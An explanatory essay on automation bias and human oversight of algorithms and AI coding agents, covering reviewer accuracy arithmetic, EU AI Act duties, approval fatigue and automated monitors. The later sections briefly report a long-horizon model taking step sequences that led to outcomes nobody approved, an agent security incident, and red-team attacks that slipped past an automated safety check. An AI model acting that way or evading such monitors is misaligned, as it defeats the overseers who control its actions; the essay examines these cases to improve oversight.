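Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or taking the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the officer refuses a valid claim because the program recommended refusal. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem the machine did not detect, as when the officer pays a fraudulent claim because the program did not flag it.

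In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often students missed events or followed wrong instructions in a simplified flying task. Some students had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. When it failed to alert them, they responded to 59 per cent of the events, while students without the computer responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they knew that the gauges were completely reliable and the computer was not.

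Complacency, which means checking a continuous process too rarely, can cause errors of omission. But a reviewer can read the whole file and still give in to the automated recommendation.

People also reject good advice. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than a person. They seem to have judged its mistakes more harshly than they would a person's. Reviewers who simply trust the machine less will reject more of its advice, both good and bad. To improve decisions, they have to recognise which recommendations are wrong.

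### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Suppose a machine gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and overturns a share w of its right ones. Then

accuracy with the reviewer = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Subtracting the machine's own accuracy, a, leaves the reviewer's contribution:

gain = (1 − a) × c − a × w

This is the share of cases in which an override is right minus the share in which it is wrong. The table applies the formula to three invented reviewers, each with 1,000 claims.

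| Reviewer | Machine's accuracy (a) | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Right answers overturned (w) | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Accuracy with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 90% | 5% | 0% | 5 | 0 | 90.5% |
| Careful | 90% | 50% | 2% | 50 | 18 | 93.2% |
| Sceptical | 90% | 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 | 87.0% |
| Sceptical, with a worse machine | 70% | 60% | 10% | 180 | 70 | 81.0% |

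The sceptical reviewer catches more of the machine's mistakes than anyone else, but she lowers the better machine's accuracy from 90 to 87 per cent. With the worse machine, the same habits raise accuracy by 11 percentage points, to 81 per cent. An office that replaced the worse machine with the better one and kept her would still see accuracy rise, and might never notice that the new machine would be more accurate alone.

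Reviewers correct as many decisions as they spoil when the probability that they overturn a wrong answer, divided by the probability that they overturn a right one, equals the machine's accuracy divided by its error rate. To avoid making results worse, a reviewer must be at least nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one when the machine is 90 per cent accurate, and 99 times as likely when it is 99 per cent accurate. Reviewers therefore need better judgement as the machine improves, although they see fewer of its mistakes to learn from.

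All mistakes count equally towards accuracy. If every good override by the sceptical reviewer prevented a wrongful refusal, and every bad one paid a claim that the office should have refused, she would be worth having with the better machine as long as a wrongful refusal did more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful payment.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. Participants saw an AI prediction and then gave their own answer. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73 per cent accurate, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. Participants' wrong overrides therefore outnumbered their correct ones by 4 in every 100 reviews. At identifying birds, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people alone reached 81 per cent and people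 with the AI 90 per cent. Participants must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. This explanation fits both results, but two tasks are limited evidence.

### Many experiments, two comparisons

A meta-analysis pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mostly evidence about reviewers.

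The studies used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference into Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
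| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI's help than alone. But where the AI performed better than people, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's alone. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference.

The comparison with the better performer is somewhat harsh. An employer has to choose a performer beforehand, but the researchers chose after seeing the scores, and the higher of two scores is partly luck, especially if they are close.

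These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone.

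This time, explanations and assigning people and AI different sub-tasks were each associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the work was also associated with better results relative to the stronger performer. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step. The two overall averages deserve more confidence because they match the earlier analysis.

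### Doctors, judges and recruiters

In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, so the training did not fully protect them from wrong advice. Because every doctor received recommendations, the trial can't show whether faulty advice led to lower scores than no advice would have.

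AI did much better in a far larger study of 463,094 women and 119 radiologists in German breast screening, published the same year by Nora Eisemann and colleagues. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI system and 5.7 when they did not, without calling more women back for further tests. The radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination, so the two groups of women may have differed, although the researchers adjusted for this.

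Part of the German system reversed the usual order of review. If a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious and the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted another look. This happened 3,959 times. Radiologists accepted the prompt in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In their 1951 report, Fitts and his colleagues preferred this arrangement, in which a machine checks a judgement that a person has already made. It gives the machine's advice less chance to shape that judgement.

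Judges in the United States often receive a computed estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw these assessments only in randomly chosen cases. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2025 that the recommendations did not significantly improve cash bail decisions, and that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions. Based on the 2024 averages, a judge who outperformed the algorithm should have gained from its advice, so those averages are a poor guide to any particular courtroom.

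In a hiring experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no racial group, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people followed its preference in up to 90 per cent of cases. A company's own recruiters might be more resistant than these online participants. But because both candidates were suitable, the bias was visible only across many decisions, and reviewers who approve one case at a time seldom see that pattern.

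Real managers don't necessarily override well either. In 2018 the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation got workers who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on useful information from interviews, those workers should have stayed longer.

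### The duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medicine. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the system's developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

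- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer, usually the organisation using the system, to assign people with the competence, training and authority for the work. If the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this second check for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Even with the check, two people looking at the same computer-selected photograph may well make the same mistake.

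Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The list includes recruitment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives 2 August 2030 for certain systems used by public authorities.

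An employer cannot avoid the duties for high-risk systems by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a program that ranks job applicants, which remains high-risk even if a manager approves the final choice.

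"Effectively" is harder to define. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts oversight with documentation, which an inspector can check against a list. An inspector can confirm that an override button exists, but finding out whether reviewers press it in the right cases requires an experiment, which is expensive and may need repeating when the system or the work changes.

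A European standard is supposed to help, because companies that follow an approved standard can presume that they meet the part of the Act it covers. In August 2026 the German standards institute, DIN, published a draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and invited comments until 7 October. It has sections on testing for automation bias, how much time a person has to react, overload, and cases where nobody could intervene in time. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers practical advice in its *Human oversight guideline*.

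The section on testing matters because awareness alone has often failed to prevent automation bias. Skitka's students showed the bias despite knowing that their computer made mistakes, and Qazi's doctors did so despite having attended a course. Laux and Ruschemeier make a related legal criticism in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, arguing that the Act's focus on providers' duties does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A provider can print a warning, but the deployer sets the reviewer's workload, such as 100 files a day.

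### Green's objection

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and found that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision.

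Studies of police and judges suggest that people who review automated decisions can miss errors and add bias of their own. In 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray studied six London trials of live facial recognition, in which the system reported 42 matches. Officers judged 26 of them credible, lost four of these people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom only 8 were the person the police wanted. The review did some good, since the 16 matches officers rejected were probably mostly wrong, but they still stopped 14 people by mistake. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. Those overrides added a bias that following the recommendation would have avoided.

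There is also good evidence that reviewers can detect a computer's errors. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a computer display some wrong risk scores. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues reported that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Staff could also draw on what the caller had told them and on the family's records.

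So "people cannot oversee algorithms" is too strong as a general rule, but Green's proposal doesn't depend on it. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start. The hotline might pass such a test, and the London police might not. Green also pointed out in 2025 that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). A trial with a realistic workload would therefore be more informative than one in which reviewers had ample time.

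### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who does not improve accuracy may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technical system even though the operator had only limited control over it.

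Her main example from industry is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Automatic equipment started pumps to replace it, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Early newspaper reports nevertheless blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

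The operators did have control, and used it to override a correct automated decision. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse. She objects to an inquiry that stops there, because the people who designed the display and put off the repair also had control, and much longer to use it. After the Tempe crash, the woman behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment, while the prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

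### Reasons to keep a reviewer

Even an inaccurate reviewer may give people a way to contest a decision. A person who was refused a loan or a benefit can explain to the reviewer why the file is wrong, and the reviewer can change the result. EU data-protection law gives people this right against certain fully automated decisions. Hearing objections is a different job from approving every recommendation, and is probably easier to do well because the objector brings new evidence.

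Local knowledge is another reason. From 2015 Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts largely by averaging a person's annual income over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The total is 26,000 dollars, so the average is

26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight

The calculation would put the person's earnings at 1,000 dollars for every fortnight on benefits, when the true figure was zero. An official who asked for payslips would have seen the mistake immediately, but the scheme had removed most of that checking. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. A reviewer who saw only the averaged figure would not have helped, so human review is useful only if the reviewer can look at evidence the machine did not use.

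The argument from accountability is weaker. It is reasonable to want a named person to answer for a decision that affects someone's home or liberty, but naming a reviewer achieves this only if the reviewer could have decided otherwise. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to reject any output, which partly achieves the match between authority and responsibility that Billings wanted. The Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on reviewers personally, though an employer may still discipline a reviewer for a bad decision.

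A reviewer can have the authority to reject automated recommendations but too little time to check them. Suppose she has seven hours for 100 recommendations, and reading a file properly takes 15 minutes. She can check only 28 properly, though she may legally reject all 100 and signs every one. Feigh and Pritchett advise finding such mismatches between control and responsibility early. The office could hire more reviewers, or have her examine 28 cases and make the manager who chose the system responsible for the other 72.

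## People who supervise AI agents

A benefits officer reviews one recommendation per claim and knows beforehand what kind it will be, but the supervisor of an AI agent knows much less about what the agent will do. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why the shop's website charges some customers twice. The agent may read forty files, run tests, change the payment code, test it again and propose putting the new version online. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so nobody could have listed the steps in advance. The owner can approve each step, watch the agent work, interrupt it, or look only at the finished change.

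Programmers have adopted this way of working more than other workers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions on Anthropic's service for outside developers, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Most of the evidence therefore concerns code, and much of it comes from companies that sell the agents.

### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In the website example, the owner decides that the double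 charges must stop, and the agent decides which lines to rewrite.

Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People who seemed to know the subject well got about twelve actions from an instruction, while novices got five. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people of intermediate skill or better. Knowledge of the problem was what counted, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert supervisor of a script that reconciles accounts. These ratings are a little circular, since a model judged both the expertise and the success from the same transcript.

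The division is similar in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system, while agents write code, monitor experiments and fix equipment problems. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI does not break the interventions down by type, so an intervention could be a one-line hint or help without which the agent would have failed.

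Agents also hand decisions back to people. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Researchers have tried to calculate this kind of deferral, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments.

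### Approving every step

Claude Code originally asked permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file, which is level 5 on the 1978 list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and calls the loss of attention that comes from approving so many *approval fatigue*. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

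A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading requests, because a careful person would approve 97 per cent of them if 97 per cent were harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Users have opinions about the things a plan covers, whereas a permission request may be the sixtieth of the day and concern a command they barely recognise.

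Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the 1,053 people, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate program judges each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

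It would be natural to use both. But the testers stopped only 6 commands that the automated check had let through, so together they would have caught

937 + 6 = 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 per cent

The human check added about half a percentage point. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the machine's, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6 per cent) of the 116 commands that the machine missed. They mostly caught commands that the machine would have caught anyway, so the testers and the machine complemented each other much less than Jordan would have hoped.

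Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent runs without interruption, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. Someone guarding a company's only copy of its accounts might read more carefully. The comparison also omits how often the automated check blocks harmless actions. Even so, a person would have to be several times as vigilant as these testers to approach 89 per cent.

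Many users had already changed the allocation themselves. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules allowing some commands to run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. If it blocks the agent repeatedly, approval goes back to the person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

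Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. In the February data, new users let every action run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, where a turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also be setting harder tasks, which need more correction. A count of interruptions also leaves out the errors that nobody noticed.

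### How many agents at once

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or about 25 hours of agent running time per person per day. If the agents ran only in office hours, each person would have about three running at once, though agents can also run overnight. A growing number of researchers had four or more running at their daily peak, including agents that other agents had started.

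Brian Elliott, a former executive at Google and Slack, told Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, that he had learned to run no more than two or three agents at once. He has heard people say that engineers should be using ten. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* opens three or four and checks on them when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing by hand when the work affects other teams.

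These are anecdotes, but the fan-out formula (neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1) gives similar numbers. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. The person's times in this table are assumptions.

| How the person works | Agent works alone | Person's time per turn | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything the agent writes | 45 seconds | 10 minutes | 1.1 |
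| Skims and replies | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 2.5 |
| Checks a long job carefully | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Glances at a long job | 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 |

The ten minutes in the first row is the time it takes to read the agent's average output of 2,400 words per turn at 240 words a minute. Comparing an average with a median is imprecise, but no plausible correction would let one person read the full output of several agents. One person can run ten agents at once if the jobs are long and the person hardly looks at the results.

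People are also handing some supervision to agents. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, repeats Kowalkiewicz's account of an Anthropic report on its own staff. According to that report, the share of agent sessions spent managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10 to 22 per cent in six months. The figure is third-hand and concerns one unusual company.

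### When output outgrows review

Programmers normally submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it is merged into the shared code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

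Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. AI caused only part of that rise; the study's main estimate of its effect is a 46 per cent increase. The company's total output grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

In the year from early 2025, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how many pull requests received each kind of review, for every 100 at the start of the period and the equivalent number a year later.

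| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but there were also 50% more reviewers, so the number per reviewer hardly changed. The median reviewer, as He and colleagues measured directly, still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments doubled. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give. The additional code got an approval without comments, a machine's review, or both.

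The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise afterwards. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measure misses many defects and does not show how hard the code will be to maintain. Human review may have been catching few important problems, the automated reviewers may have caught those problems instead, or the harm may not have appeared yet.

Other reviewers describe the same pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviewed 24. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56 per cent and easier for 22 per cent. Only about 9 per cent of the people they emailed took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been keener to respond or too busy to respond.

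People who used AI to review code reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because those with the longest queues were the most likely to try it. Most people who used it thought it made their reviews better and faster. Developers rated measures taken earlier in the process as the most helpful, such as having authors put a change through a preliminary review before asking a colleague to read it.

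### What carries over from older automation

Approval fatigue closely resembles the complacency in the gauge experiments, except that the agent's supervisor performs an action every time. The 1951 group wanted human tasks to be active so that people would stay alert. Clicking "approve" is active in a sense, but it can become automatic, so activity alone isn't enough to keep supervisors alert.

People who supervise AI agents can also lose the picture of what the system is doing, and this now affects both the developer who submits a change and the one who reviews it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49 per cent of developers said they more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, and 26 per cent said less often. One interviewee asked an author about a choice and was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Reviewers used to be able to ask the person who had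 worked out the change. They also read a trusted colleague's code less closely, but that shortcut fails when they don't know how much of the code the colleague has read.

Supervising an AI agent is easier in some ways than supervising an autopilot. A supervisor can often test software before anyone relies on it and restore the old version if it fails. In the February study, 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though a model made that estimate from limited context. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would take about eight that nobody could undo.

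Agents are harder to check in that their tasks are open-ended, and no instrument shows whether an agent has solved the right problem, although tests do this for part of the work. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but damaged the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after accepting the fix. Bainbridge wanted automatic equipment to fail obviously, but Clark says agents often go wrong without crashing or showing an error message.

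A supervisor can also ask an agent why it changed a file and get an answer in plain English, whereas a pilot puzzled by an autopilot has only the panel to go on. These answers might restore some of the supervisor's lost understanding of the work. Among the surveyed developers who described how they used AI in reviewing, 79 per cent used it to understand a change. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, its explanation may contain the same misunderstanding, even if it is clearly written. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled don't settle how much explanations help.

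The third difference is that agents act together. One agent may divide a job among several others, whose work the supervisor never sees directly, and several people's agents may be changing the same code. One team in the interviews had interdependent pull requests open at the same time, so a reviewer could not tell what accepting any one of them would do. Such dependencies violate the assumption behind fan-out that machines need help independently of one another.

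### Machines that watch agents

Approving steps one at a time has another weakness, even if the reviewer never tires, because steps that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. For example, an employee who may spend £50 without asking can use up a £5,000 budget in a hundred permitted purchases, so someone also has to check the total.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company reached this conclusion. Its earlier controls mostly judged one action at a time, blocking some and sending others to the user for approval. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, and it paused access. In some cases, each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

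A person can't easily review a sequence of actions that lasts for days. The supervisor would have to remember thousands of actions and notice a slow change of direction, much like the watching that people did badly in Mackworth's clock test. OpenAI therefore built an automated monitor that follows the whole sequence. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and decides whether the agent should continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

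Later that summer, after a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Automated monitors had taken over much of the watching, but people made the decision to pause, and managers kept the authority to stop a whole programme of work.

An automated monitor can fail too, and by then the person backing it up may have stopped watching. In Anthropic's own experiment, its automated check missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the check with attacks designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the miss rate across these attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Those are good results for a filter, but someone still has to look for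 what it misses. Bainbridge asked in 1983 who notices when the alarm fails, and there is still no better answer.

### How much autonomy to allow

One group wants people to check more, or at least to keep checking everything. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian, which produces a free operating system, and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request, both for security and so that a person is responsible. The security argument is weaker if reviewers approve changes without comment. A bad reviewer can still be held responsible, but this may also produce the kind of convenient culprit that Elish described.

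Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that present agents make oversight difficult and that prolonged use of AI erodes the abilities oversight requires. They therefore want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities, with designs that support critical judgement and working practices that counteract the loss of skill. This is a position paper, and the evidence that skills fade comes largely from other kinds of automation, but the survey's finding that some authors cannot explain their own changes fits the argument well.

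Others want fewer, better-chosen checkpoints. Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval of every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, writing in The Business Times (*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*), proposes that banks ask for human judgement on a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient, but not when an agent is assembling documents. He cites an estimate by the consultants McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one banking agent. Both companies would gain from lighter supervision, so their evidence needs close scrutiny, but simple arithmetic supports the case for fewer requests. A person who spends half an hour a day on approvals has nine seconds for each of 200 requests, or five minutes for each of six.

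There is a strong case against asking people to approve every step, but the case for a few well-chosen checkpoints is mostly inferred from it. None of these studies measured whether people who get six requests a day catch the dangerous one. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, which is encouraging, though some of those rejections may have been mistaken. Someone must also choose the checkpoints, and an open-ended agent may cause harm at a point where nobody thought to put one.

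A third position is to have machines do the routine monitoring and people handle the exceptions. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne, quoted in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026), thinks agents will move too fast for a person in the loop and wants people to oversee the safeguards. The software company StrongDM has gone further and instructs its agents that people must not review the code. This approach of leaving people the exceptions has the best experimental support where the danger is easy to recognise, as in the test with 1,053 people, and much less where the question is whether the work was worth doing. It also leaves people with only the hardest cases and little ordinary work to keep them in practice.

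Finally, in 2025 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents because, in Anthropic's summary, risk grows with autonomy. This sets an upper limit and is compatible with any of the other positions below it, but it is hard to decide when an agent has reached that limit. In the five-level scheme of Feng and his colleagues, even the most autonomous agent has an observer who can stop it, but an observer with ten agents running and five minutes for each will not know when to do so on most days.
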